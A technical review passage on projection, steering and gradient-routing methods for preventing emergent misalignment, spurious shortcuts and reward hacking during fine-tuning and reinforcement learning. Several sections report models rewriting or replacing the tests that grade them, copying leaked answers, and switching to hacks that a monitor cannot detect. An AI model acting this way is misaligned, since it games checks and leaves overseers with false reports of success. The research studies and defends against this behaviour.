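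Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list two CAFT results for insecure code. With directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, misalignment was 0.5% and the model wrote vulnerable code for 84.8% of prompts. With directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable features, the figures were 2.4% and 87.3%. GRASP did better on both measures after three epochs, but the CAFT figures appear to come from earlier published work, so the comparison may also reflect other differences between the experiments.

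The human inspection is essential to CAFT. According to Nadaf's account of the original experiments, removing the leading principal components without inspecting them eliminated the misalignment but also destroyed the model's ability to do the intended task. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well as CAFT, so CAFT is mainly useful when developers can't change the data.

Like any activation projection, CAFT changes both the activations and the error signal that flows back through them. In comments on an online forum, Casademunt, the CAFT paper's first author, describes experiments that separate these effects. One version subtracted the same amount from the activations but let the full error signal through, and the other projected only the error signal.

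The results differed between the two models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Mistral family. In one, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as full CAFT, while blocking only the gradients did not work. In the other, changing only the activations did not reduce misalignment, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of CAFT's effect.

This is the best evidence outside GRASP that blocking gradients alone can prevent the trait, but it concerns a different gradient. Casademunt's version keeps the error signal from pushing earlier layers to change their output along the unwanted directions. Later layers can still increase the weights they apply to those directions. Casademunt suggests that the failure in one model may have come from such an increase, or from the model learning to use other easily available misaligned directions. The other model may have had no easy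 alternative.

Casademunt also investigated why changing the activations helped in only one model. Subtracting a projection moves the activations in a direction that depends on where they started. In follow-up experiments, adding a fixed vector during training worked in both models, but relative to the average projection on the training data, the vector had to be negative in the model where changing the activations had worked and positive in the other. CAFT may therefore have helped in the first model because it pushed the activations *towards* misalignment during training.

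### Preventative steering

Preventative steering is an established method for preventing a trait by pushing the model towards it during fine-tuning. Researchers add the trait's direction to the activations, so the model already behaves as though it had the trait. Training then tends to build less of the trait into the weights. When the researchers remove the added vector after training, much of the trait should disappear.

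*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include an instruction to show the trait. Both methods reduce the pressure on the weights to learn the trait, whereas gradient projection leaves that pressure in place and blocks some of the ways the weights could respond to it.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models with training data that directly taught sycophancy or hallucination. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these traits to 89–100% on their measure. With the strongest steering they tried, sycophancy was 28% in Llama-3.1-8B but still 60% and 76% in two Qwen models, and hallucination was 70–95%. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

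However, steering did change how often the models answered harmful requests. On one safety test, steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of attacks on the smaller Qwen model from 72.3% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have made the model refuse less often, and steering seems to have counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and in Llama it raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences like this may be noise. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured misalignment and task performance but not this kind of side effect.

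Steering activations away from the persona direction during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt did this while training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three training runs. With a random direction of the same size, it was between 15.5% and 19.4%. They argue that training compensated for the steering by learning more of the persona, and that the excess remained when the steering stopped.

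Unlike a constant push, projection sets the component along the direction to zero whatever its previous value. Casademunt suggests projection may be better suited to spurious correlations, where the goal is to stop the model from using information along an axis in either direction. Preventative steering may suit traits that help the model fit its training data, since it supplies the trait from outside.

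### Why do the gradient results differ?

Differences between the judges are unlikely to be the reason. Nadaf used a different judge from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, but the same thresholds of 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence. Drake and Eberstadt also used a Qwen model as judge, and it agreed with GPT-4o on misalignment for 97.8% of 678 answers. Nadaf's contrast between activations and gradients comes from one study with one judge, so differences between judges cannot explain it. The choice of questions does affect the rates, so GRASP's 4.0% and Nadaf's 27.7% are not comparable measures of how strongly each model had acquired the trait.

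Training length doesn't explain the difference either. Nadaf's gradient projection failed within one epoch, while GRASP still worked after three.

The choice of direction is a better explanation. A direction in the activations shows where a trait appears, but training may produce the trait by changing the activations along a different direction. Suppose an early layer outputs two numbers, h and p, where p represents the persona, and a later layer with fixed weights adds 2h to p. If the loss falls by 1 for every unit of p after the later layer, the early layer receives a gradient of −2 for h and −1 for p. Projecting p out of the early layer's weight gradient leaves the −2, so training still raises h, and the later layer adds two units to p for every unit of h.

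Blocking the error signal for p after the later layer, as in Casademunt's experiment, removes both parts of this gradient. Projecting the activations there removes p itself, however it arose. This could explain why Nadaf's activation projection succeeded when the weight-gradient projection failed, and why blocking gradients still worked in one of Casademunt's models. Under LoRA, any pretrained connection from h to p also remains available throughout training.

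GRASP partly avoids this problem by taking its directions from the weight changes. In the example, an ordinary fine-tune would mostly change h, and GRASP would block that change. GRASP outperformed the labelled direction in the same model, which fits this account. But Nadaf's second subspace also came from weight changes, and blocking it had very little effect, so the source of the directions can't be the whole explanation.

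Nadaf's second subspace differed from GRASP's directions in several other ways. It came from other models instead of a fine-tune on the same data, combined many matrices into one set of output directions, and covered two matrices per layer instead of seven. It may have missed much of what this fine-tune would change.

How well projection works may also depend on the training data. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, then kept only the largest singular directions of its weight change. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more directions, so no single direction per matrix carried the trait. In the same family of models, LoRA on insecure code shifted the activations towards the persona, but full fine-tuning on the same code did not. A rank-one projection might therefore work better on insecure code than on openly bad advice. GRASP's results are consistent with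 this, since it eliminated misalignment from insecure code but only reduced it from bad advice, though the two models also differed greatly in size.

Ordinary training choices can have effects as large as GRASP's. Drake and Eberstadt found 3.4% misalignment after LoRA on insecure code and 0.3% after full fine-tuning, both without projection. Nadaf's fine-tunes on insecure code gave rates from 1.8% to 5.2%, and those on the educational version, which is supposed to be harmless, gave 4.5% to 8.0%. Because the rates are so low and variable, a fall from 4.0% to zero in a single run is weaker evidence than it looks.

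Nadaf's fine-tune on financial advice would be a better test for GRASP because more than a quarter of the model's answers were misaligned, and that rate hardly varied between random controls. Comparing GRASP on this fine-tune with projecting out the largest direction from a harmless fine-tune would show whether GRASP blocks the trait or merely changes how the model trains.

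## Does gradient projection reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning?

The fine-tuning experiments so far used fixed training data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a *proxy reward*, an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls what they want the *true reward*. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without accomplishing the intended task.

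A reward hack plays the same role as the background in Waterbirds, because it gives the model a second way to score well. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a simple case by putting the correct answer to each maths problem in its prompt, disguised as a problem ID. A model could earn full reward by solving the problem or by copying the ID. Qwen2.5-3B learned to copy. It failed when the researchers removed the ID or replaced it with a wrong number, which shows that it relied on the shortcut.

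### The unwanted direction can change during training

In a common algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer gets an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then adjusts the answer's log-probability in proportion to A. Suppose one of eight answers hacks and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The hack has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38. If seven of the eight hack, each hack's advantage is only 0.38, and if all eight earn full reward, every advantage is zero. A rare hack is therefore strongly reinforced as soon as the model samples it. Before then it contributes nothing to the gradient, so a nuisance subspace estimated early in training could miss it.

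Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed such a change within single training runs. They let two small language models rewrite the tests that graded their code. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new versions. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they returned to hacking with a different method, replacing the tests with print statements that always passed. This happened with all five random seeds for both models. When the problems were easier, one of the models kept solving them and never went back to hacking.

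The models' representation of shortcuts changed much less. Wu and Tang estimated a "shortcut" direction as a difference of means, using pairs of sentences unrelated to code. When they estimated it again after reinforcement learning, its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99. The direction also separated hacking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. But a stable direction does not imply that the weight changes that produce one hack also produce the next.

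Wu and Tang removed the shortcut component from the activations while the models wrote their training answers, rather than projecting weight gradients. This reduced hacking from 99.9% to 72.3% in one model and from 78.9% to 53.4% in the other. Using the same direction to lower the rewards of suspicious answers worked better, reducing hacking to 24.9% and 15.1%.

### Allowing only trusted directions

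Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, do project the weight gradient, but they don't try to find the bad directions. Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), estimates some good ones and blocks everything else:

1. Fine-tune the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data.
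2. Decompose each matrix's weight change by singular value decomposition, and keep the first K output directions as the columns of U.
3. Give each direction a weight αᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σ_K), where σᵢ is its singular value, and put these weights on the diagonal of a matrix Λ.
4. During reinforcement learning, replace every gradient G with UΛUᵀG.

With K = 1, TDGA keeps exactly the part of the gradient that the left projection (I − UUᵀ)G would remove. GRASP blocks one dimension of each matrix, whereas TDGA at rank 1 allows updates along only one, or 0.05% of the output dimensions in a matrix with 2,048 outputs. At higher ranks, TDGA also gives more weight to the stronger directions. For example, if the two singular values are 3 and 1, gradient components of 4 and 4 become 3 and 1.

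A small step along the projected gradient still raises the proxy reward, so TDGA does not remove the incentive to hack. It also does not constrain which inputs a layer responds to, so a layer can learn to respond to the leaked answer in the prompt, provided that it writes its response along a trusted direction. This could be a serious gap, since the model writes the same number whether it solves the problem or copies the answer.

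Deng and colleagues chose this constraint because the direction of the weight change was more stable in a clean run than in a hacking run. They compared the largest output direction of the weight change at step 20 with the one at step 80. The cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 in the clean run. In the hacking run it was roughly 0.2 lower and fell below 0.1 in some layers. However, the model in the hacking run learned its shortcut between those two steps, and learning a legitimate new skill might change the direction just as much. The comparison shows that hacking and a change of direction occur together, but not that the change causes the hacking.

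### Did TDGA prevent hacking or delay it?

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 of the maths problems with leaked answers and held out another 1,498. They compared TDGA with ordinary reinforcement learning and with two methods that favour flat optima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the objective. These two methods are sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and the gradient regularisation of Ackermann and colleagues, which penalises the squared length of the gradient.

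With ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The other two baselines delayed this only slightly. The table shows the true reward, which Deng and colleagues measured without the leaked answers.

| Method | After one epoch | After two epochs | Highest at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.19 | 0 | 0.505 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.39 | 0 | 0.509 |
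| SAM | 0.44 | 0 | 0.525 |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.541 |

The two-epoch column probably stops too early to establish the prevention it seems to show. If the stated batch size counts answers, each step covers 256 problems and two epochs take about 190 steps. Deng and colleagues report that ranks 5 and 10 remained unhacked until 200 steps, so the column would end just before the hacking began. They describe the method as delaying hacking, and the results for ranks 5 and 10 fit that description. Rank 1 did not reach the hacking plateau within 400 steps, and what would have happened after that is unknown.

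It is also unclear how much the choice of directions mattered. Confining training to a tiny part of the weight space probably slows all learning, including the learning of shortcuts. The peak true rewards are all between 0.505 and 0.541, so TDGA mainly kept a score that the other methods also reached before they collapsed. Deng and colleagues did not try a random subspace or a lower learning rate, either of which might have produced a similar delay. They present the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole.

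Deng and colleagues also project the gradient instead of the update, and they do not report how much of the final weight change stayed in the trusted subspace. An optimiser such as Adam could have moved much of that change outside the subspace, because the projection blocks nearly every direction.

Supervised steps may not give the right subspace for reinforcement learning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that supervised fine-tuning tends to change a pretrained model along the main singular directions of its weights, while reinforcement learning mostly avoids them. When they trained only the weights most closely associated with those directions, reinforcement learning gave the worst results of the options they tried. *GCPO* (2026) bars reinforcement learning updates from a model's dominant input and output directions.

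These results suggest that a subspace from supervised steps may exclude much of what clean reinforcement learning would use. Deng and colleagues could check this by measuring how much of the gradient from a run without the loophole falls inside that subspace. The results do not directly contradict TDGA, because the main directions of a weight matrix can differ from those of a weight *change*.

### Routing hacks to a removable adapter

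Another approach is gradient routing, which confines unwanted learning to a part of the network that developers later delete. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two small adapters, one of them removable, to Qwen3-8B and trained it on arithmetic puzzles in which it could tamper with the tests. A monitor detected only one of three kinds of hack. Flagged answers updated only the removable adapter, and all others updated both. The researchers also changed how Adam estimates gradient sizes, because Adam would otherwise cancel the differences in scale that routing creates.

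When they used the monitor to penalise hacks instead, the model replaced the detectable kind with an undetectable one, which appeared in about 26% of its answers. With routing, the model hacked 1.6% of the time after they deleted the removable adapter, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. In a control where they trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, it still hacked about 22% of the time, so routing itself accounts for much of the benefit.

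Ward and colleagues suggest a reason specific to reinforcement learning. During training, the model can still earn reward through the detected hack, so other hacks offer little advantage. In the eight-answer example, a new hack gets no advantage if every answer already earns full reward. If a projection instead stops the model from learning the detected hack, that reward remains unclaimed, so training strongly reinforces a second hack when the model finds it. The projection then helps only if it also blocks the directions that the second hack needs.

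### Can a steering vector replace the monitor?

A blog post that Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work describes an attempt to route gradients without labelling the model's answers. The steering vector was the difference in mean activations between honest and cheating programming solutions, taken from about 20 pairs. During training, each answer's position along this vector determined whether its gradient updated an adapter for deployment or a quarantine adapter. The model was Qwen3-4B, and it could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests.

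To save time, the author added four ready-made hacks to the model's own answers, about 28 per batch, for the first 30 steps. The table shows the hacking rate after training, with the quarantine adapter removed in runs that used one.

| Direction used for routing | Hacking at deployment |
|---|---|
| No routing | 32.3% |
| Cheating minus honest solutions | 0.0% |
| Vampires minus werewolves | 0.0% |
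| Random | 9.4% |

The vampire direction was a *placebo*, a meaningful direction unrelated to the task. It worked as well as the cheating direction, so the success did not depend on the vector representing cheating. According to the author, the early hacks came from another source while the honest attempts came from the model itself, so the vector only had to separate two sources of text, which almost any meaningful direction could do.

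The cheating direction did better than a random one, which would have looked convincing without the placebo. But the random direction, unlike the cheating direction and the placebo, lay outside the adapter's subspace. The gap might also be partly chance, since 9.4% would be three answers in a single evaluation of 32 prompts.

### The result in a more realistic setting

The author then removed the ready-made hacks and tested how well different directions could classify the model's own answers. The measure was F₀.₅, which combines precision P, the share of flagged answers that are really hacks, with recall R, the share of hacks that get flagged:

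F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

It gives more weight to precision, because routing an honest solution to the quarantine adapter means deleting what the model learned from it. Previous work shows that routing still works when many labels are missing, but the author notes that nobody has tested how well it works when honest solutions are wrongly flagged.

No steering vector scored above 0.45. In the space of weight gradients, a vector from the model's own solutions scored 0.44, the placebo scored 0.37, and a vector from hand-written solutions scored 0.19. Even a direction fitted to the true labels scored at most 0.69, so the labels were not the only obstacle. Full training runs confirmed that the vectors were too imprecise for routing.

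This seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.97 that Wu and Tang found, and with *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which reports that difference-of-means probes detect reward hacking easily. The discrepancy may be partly due to how common the hacks were. If half of all answers are hacks, a detector that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of other answers has an F₀.₅ of 0.94. If only 2% are hacks, most of its flags are false alarms and its F₀.₅ is 0.31, although its AUROC can be the same in both cases. Hacks are rare early in training, when routing needs to start working.

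Gradients may still contain a better signal than these vectors could extract. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) used gradients to detect hacking on logic problems. Its F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 73 even without selecting the most useful layers. A method by Wang and colleagues, which measures how early in its reasoning a model can give the rewarded answer, scored around 60.

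The author also tried a version with no classifier, starting the two adapters from opposite ends of the cheating direction in the hope that each would attract the matching gradients. The trained model hacked 52.9% of the time, and removing the quarantine adapter reduced this to 19.5%. But when the author swapped the two starting points, the deployed model still hacked only about 22% of the time. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from deleting half of the trained adapter, regardless of what that half had learned.

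### What each design needs and what would test it

TDGA needs clean examples of the task but no knowledge of the hack, which is useful when developers don't know what loopholes exist. It can miss a hack whose updates lie along the trusted directions, and it can block legitimate skills missing from the clean examples. The steering vector needs examples of cheating, real or invented. It can miss hacks that don't resemble those examples, and false positives can remove legitimate learning.

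TDGA should be compared with two random controls. The first should keep the same number of output directions as TDGA. Random directions contain very little of the gradient, though, so the model might avoid hacking simply because it hardly learns anything. The second control should therefore keep the same share of the gradient's squared length. If one trusted direction in a matrix with 2,048 outputs contains 5% of the squared length, a random subspace would need about 102 directions to match it. Each control matches TDGA in only one of these respects, so TDGA has to outperform both for the result to be convincing.

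Each random control also needs several draws, because a random direction can affect behaviour. In an experiment that steered a language model's storytelling, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and 7.8 at another.

The placebo for TDGA would be a subspace from clean supervised steps on an unrelated task, such as translation. If it delayed hacking just as long, the benefit would come from restricting training rather than from knowledge of maths. The test should also compare models at the same true reward, because a slower learner will hack later even if it is just as likely to hack once it has learned the same amount. For the steering vector, the equivalent test would route with several placebo directions in an environment where the model produces every hack and every honest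 solution itself.

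## Why can the dependence return by another route?

With the projection, using the spurious feature would still lower the training loss. In the two-feature regression from earlier, a single layer with its spurious axis blocked had no other way to use the feature, and its weights settled at (0.8, 0). Adding a second trainable layer is enough to change that result.

Fel and colleagues show this with a linear model in which an encoder W turns the input x into hidden activations z = Wx, and a readout w turns these into a prediction. The input contains core features and one spurious feature x_s, whose encoder weights are the column W_s. The encoder starts with a separate direction for each input feature, as a pretrained network might, and the readout trains on top of it until the model fits the data as well as a linear model can. By then the model relies on x_s.

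At that point they project out the directions that encode x_s, with P = I − AAᵀ, where the columns of A span those directions. Both layers then continue training with the projection in place, so the prediction is

ŷ = wᵀPWx

### The rebuild equation

Let δ = ŷ − y be the error on one example, and let E[·] be the average over the training data. With squared loss and very small steps, gradient descent changes the two layers at the rates

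dW/dt = −(Pw) E[δx]ᵀ

dw/dt = −PW E[δx]

Both rates contain P, so neither layer changes along the blocked directions, and the old encoding of x_s stays frozen. The spurious column as a whole still changes:

dW_s/dt = −(Pw) E[δx_s]

Pw, the part of the readout that remains after the projection, sets the direction in which the new encoding grows. It can't be zero in a useful model, because the core features affect the output through it.

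E[δx_s] measures how strongly the errors vary with the spurious feature. In a fully trained model it is zero, because training could use any remaining correlation to lower the loss further. The projection then removes the feature's contribution, β_s x_s, from every prediction. This adds −β_s x_s to each error, so if x_s has variance one, E[δx_s] changes from zero to −β_s.

W_s does not appear on the right-hand side, so the new encoding grows from the first step even if the projection is exact. If it grew in proportion to its own size, as in dW_s/dt = kW_s, an exact projection would prevent that growth. Fel and colleagues calculate that the first step at learning rate η raises the prediction's coefficient on x_s by about η‖Pw‖²β_s. An inexact projection leaves some of the feature in place but barely affects how fast the rest returns.

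Suppose the two-feature regression has two hidden units, one that reads only the core feature and one that reads only the spurious feature, with readout weights of 0.6 and 0.4. We then project out the second unit's activation and keep training both layers with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Steps after the projection | Core coefficient | Spurious coefficient | Error in training | Error once the correlation breaks |
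|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Many | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The model ends with the same coefficients it had before the projection, although the projection is still in place. The first unit, which used to depend only on the core feature, now depends on the spurious one too. Removing the projection at this point would raise the spurious coefficient from 0.4 to 0.8, because the frozen second unit would contribute its old 0.4 again.

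### Gradient projection leaves another route open

Fel and colleagues analyse only activation projection. The following equations for gradient projection are not from their paper, but they use the same model. The forward pass is now the ordinary one, ŷ = wᵀWx, and a left projection removes the blocked directions from the encoder's gradient:

dW/dt = −(Pw) E[δx]ᵀ

dw/dt = −W E[δx]

The encoder's equation is unchanged, so W_s still has the growth term −(Pw) E[δx_s], but the readout's equation no longer contains P. Along a blocked direction a, the readout's weight changes at the rate −aᵀW E[δx], which is generally not zero if the encoder already encodes the spurious feature along a. The readout can therefore learn to use an encoding that the projection did not remove.

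The error term can start from a different value, though, because gradient projection removes nothing from the prediction. If the model already relies on x_s and fits the data, E[δx] is zero and nothing changes, which is the freezing described earlier. The growth term matters when a pretrained encoder already encodes the feature but the readout does not yet use it. The errors then contain everything the feature could contribute, as they do after an activation projection.

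In the two-unit example, suppose the readout starts at (0.6, 0) and the projection blocks changes to the second unit's incoming weights. After one step, the spurious coefficient is 0.28, compared with 0.08 under activation projection. Most of the 0.28 comes from the readout, whose weight on the second unit rose from 0 to 0.2.

Ordinary training would have taken the same first step. The error signal that reaches a hidden unit is proportional to the readout's weight on that unit. The weight on the second unit was zero, so the projection had nothing to remove. Something similar may have happened in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, where fine-tuning barely wrote to the persona subspace and blocking that subspace in the weight gradient left misalignment almost unchanged.

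Projecting the readout's gradient as well keeps the readout's weight on the second unit at zero. The prediction is then the same with or without P in the forward pass, so training follows the same steps as in the table. Training still ends at (0.6, 0.4) because the encoder can encode the spurious feature in the first unit.

Blocking a direction taken from the weight changes might work better. In this model the encoder's gradient is the outer product of w and E[δx], so training updates the encoder along w, wherever the old encoding was, and a direction taken from the weight changes would lie close to w. This might be one reason why GRASP's directions kept working for three epochs, while misalignment returned with a labelled direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute that return to re-encoding.

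But blocking every change along w would also stop the encoder from learning the core feature. A rank-one projection that blocks only the link from x_s to w avoids this, and at first it completely stops the dependence on x_s from returning. In a model with more hidden units, however, training the readout would turn w away from the blocked direction, and the spurious column could then start to grow.

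### When no route remains

The dependence cannot return, however, if the feature enters the network through a single input coordinate, the weights on that coordinate start at zero, and a right projection blocks it. The column W_s then receives no update and stays at zero. The hidden activations therefore do not depend on x_s, so no later layer can learn to use it. The single-layer regression met these conditions, which is why it ended at (0.8, 0).

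If the weights on the coordinate start at nonzero values, the encoder passes the feature on and later layers can learn to use it. If a second matrix also multiplies the input, it needs the same protection. If another input carries a copy of the feature, the network can use the copy. A column in a table of patient records could meet all these conditions, but deleting it would be simpler. Photographs can't meet them, because a pixel that shows water in one image may show a bird in another.

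Freezing the encoder also removes the growth term, since W_s cannot change. This fits the strong Waterbirds results described earlier, where Fel and colleagues trained only the readout.

### Residual networks

Most modern networks are residual, so each block adds its output to a shared stream of activations:

rⁱ = rⁱ⁻¹ + fᵢ(rⁱ⁻¹)

Fel and colleagues place a projection after block j and work out how training changes the blocks before it. The stream carries the error signal back to all of them directly, as well as through the blocks in between. If block i ends by multiplying some internal activations gᵢ by a weight matrix, the direct path adds the term

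−(Pw) E[δgᵢ]ᵀ

to that matrix's rate of change. Here w describes how the layers above the projection read the stream, treated as approximately linear. This is the rebuild equation again, with gᵢ in place of the input. Every block whose internal activations vary with the background therefore receives a push to write the background where later layers already read.

The projection completely freezes only what the last matrix of block j writes along the blocked directions. Earlier blocks can still write there, and a block between them and the projection can copy the feature into other directions. Blocks after the projection also add their outputs to the stream, so they can put the feature back into the blocked subspace. Keeping that subspace empty would require a projection after every later block. In a language model, attention can also bring the feature in from other positions in the text.

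Projecting the gradients of only one matrix is weaker still, because training can freely change every other matrix that writes to the residual stream. Blocking the same output directions in all of these matrices would prevent training from increasing how much of the feature they write in those directions, but any of them could still write the feature along Pw.

### How widely a shortcut spreads through a network

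Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured which parts of an image classifier are responsible for a shortcut in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They divided each network into six blocks and trained two copies in parallel, one on clean images and one on biased ones. In the biased Waterbirds images, the background matched the bird almost every time. The copies shared some of their blocks, so chosen blocks could learn from clean images while the others learned from biased ones.

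In one test, a handwritten digit that matched the label was blended strongly into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. A single block of the network then learned from clean photographs while the other five learned from biased ones. Even the best choice of block removed only 49% to 76% of the extra error caused by the bias, depending on the architecture. Training a block on clean data is a stronger intervention than gradient projection, which only removes part of what the block learns from biased data.

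Training ResNet-18, a standard network, on the biased Waterbirds images raised its error on clean images from 2.1% to 18.2%. Letting the first block learn from clean images removed 7% of this increase. Letting the first three blocks do so removed 37%, and letting the first five do so removed essentially all of it.

In the reverse experiment, the first four blocks learned from biased images and the last two from clean ones, and only about 5% of the increase remained. When only the last block learned from clean images, about a third remained. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier blocks mainly encode the spurious feature, while later ones mainly lose the core feature.

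The pattern also depended on the task. In photographs of faces, where gender was a spurious predictor of hair colour, the network encoded gender mostly in the fifth block, whereas the digits were encoded earlier. A good layer to intervene on for one dataset may therefore be a poor choice for another.

### Following the direction as it moves

Fel and colleagues also observed re-encoding when they trained all the weights of a DINOv2 encoder on Waterbirds. They penalized reliance on the background direction instead of projecting gradients, but the penalty likewise acted on one direction while the background still predicted the label. Without a penalty, the background direction hardly moved during training. With a penalty on the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the encoder's representation of the background gradually shifted to directions the penalty did not cover.

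The obvious remedy is to re-estimate the direction periodically. In one set of experiments, Fel and colleagues did this every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps and repeated each setting ten times. When they re-estimated every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. With longer gaps, the classifier's reliance on the background could grow back between refreshes, and accuracy dropped temporarily after each refresh.

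How often to refresh depends on how fast the feature returns, and therefore on the learning rate. Each refresh also restarts the process by removing the contribution the model had just rebuilt. The errors then vary with the background again, and E[δx_s] moves away from zero.

The new direction can also overlap with the core feature, as the linear model predicts. In a ResNet-50 trained with a fresh LEACE erasure at every step, most of the background direction was orthogonal to its original direction within 20 steps. The background direction's cosine similarity with the bird direction rose from 0.14 to 0.44, so each new erasure removed more information about the bird.

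Refreshing the nuisance subspace would help gradient projection less, because it would freeze whatever the network has already learned along the new direction. Removing that part from the weights would damage the core feature wherever the two overlap.

### What happens when the refits are frequent

Fel and colleagues tested refitting more systematically in a small residual network, this time projecting activations. The input had six core features and one spurious feature, all independent. The network had one block before the projection and one after it, each with a ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero. Every K steps, they found the direction that currently carried the spurious feature and projected it out in place of the previous one.

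One experiment measured the network's accuracy immediately after a fresh projection to test whether the network still depended on a linear encoding. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the spurious feature and 0.652 without it. The results come from one random seed.

| Time between refits | Can a linear probe read the feature? | Accuracy just after a fresh projection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | yes (R² of 0.90 to 0.93) | about 0.50 |
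| 10 steps or fewer | no (R² at most 0.014) | 0.80 |

R² is the share of the feature's variation that the probe can predict. With slow refits, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the feature between refits, and each new projection removed it. Accuracy fell well below 0.652 because the rebuilt encoding shared its direction with core features, so the projection removed those features too.

With frequent refits, the network performed almost as well as if there were no projection. It had learned to encode the spurious feature nonlinearly, roughly as the product of that feature and some combination of core features. Suppose the spurious feature s and a core feature c are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A unit that outputs sc is positive half the time whether s is +1 or −1, so a linear readout of that unit can't recover s. But a later layer that also receives c can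 recover s by multiplying sc by c, since c² = 1.

ReLU units produce such products without any special training. For any numbers a and b,

½(|a + b| − |a − b|) = ab / max(|a|, |b|)

and when both are +1 or −1, the right-hand side is simply ab. The output of a unit that computes ReLU(a + b) contains half of this term, along with half of b itself. If b is the spurious feature, a linear projection removes the plain b and leaves the product.

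The code is therefore present from the start, but it is weak and no later layer has learned to decode it. Strengthening the code and learning to decode it each bring little benefit without the other, so both start slowly. The linear rebuild has no such delay because the readout along Pw already exists, so the dependence returns through the nonlinear code only when frequent refits keep interrupting the linear rebuild.

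The 20-step boundary can shift during training. In a second set of runs with five seeds, the network was refitted every 20 steps. It rebuilt a linear encoding each time at first, but had switched to the nonlinear code in every run after 600 to 800 steps. Its accuracy after a fresh projection was then about 0.79, compared with the 0.608 attainable without the feature. When Fel and colleagues removed the block after the projection, nothing could decode the product, and accuracy fell to chance.

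Gradient projection puts less pressure on a network to develop such a code, because it leaves linear encodings in the forward pass. Later layers can use these encodings directly, which is faster to learn.

### When a short run keeps the benefit

In the table for the two-unit example, two training steps undo about two-thirds of the increase in training error that the projection caused. At that point, the model's error when the correlation breaks is 0.38. This rises to 0.56 with more training, so stopping early would keep most of the projection's benefit.

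Fel and colleagues explain this for a spurious feature that has correlation ρ with a combination of core features. After an exact projection, the loss can fall in two ways: the model can rebuild the spurious feature, or it can rely more on the core features that overlap with it. At first it does both. Later it slowly shifts weight from the core features back to the spurious one. If both kinds of feature learn at the same basic speed μ, the share of the original reliance that has returned by time t is

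1 − ½(e^(−μ(1+ρ)t) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)t))

The first exponential describes the fast phase and the second the slow one. The core coefficients peak between the two phases, at

t = ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) / (2μρ)

Their formulas give the following results for a model that stops at this peak.

| Correlation ρ | Reliance that has returned | Share of the added loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 11% |
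| 0.8 | 58% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 2% |

At a correlation of 0.95, stopping early avoids nearly half of the original reliance with almost no increase in training loss. With uncorrelated features, about 86% of the reliance would have returned by the time the loss had recovered this far. At a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent figure is 67%, so the overlap makes little difference. The two-unit example does better than the formula predicts at the same correlation because the network learns the core coefficient faster than the spurious one.

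A short fine-tune is therefore most likely to keep the benefit when the network already encodes the core features and they can replace most of what the spurious feature contributed. The run must also end before the slow phase has gone far, and that phase advances faster at a higher learning rate. A projection that looks successful after a short run might fail after a longer one.

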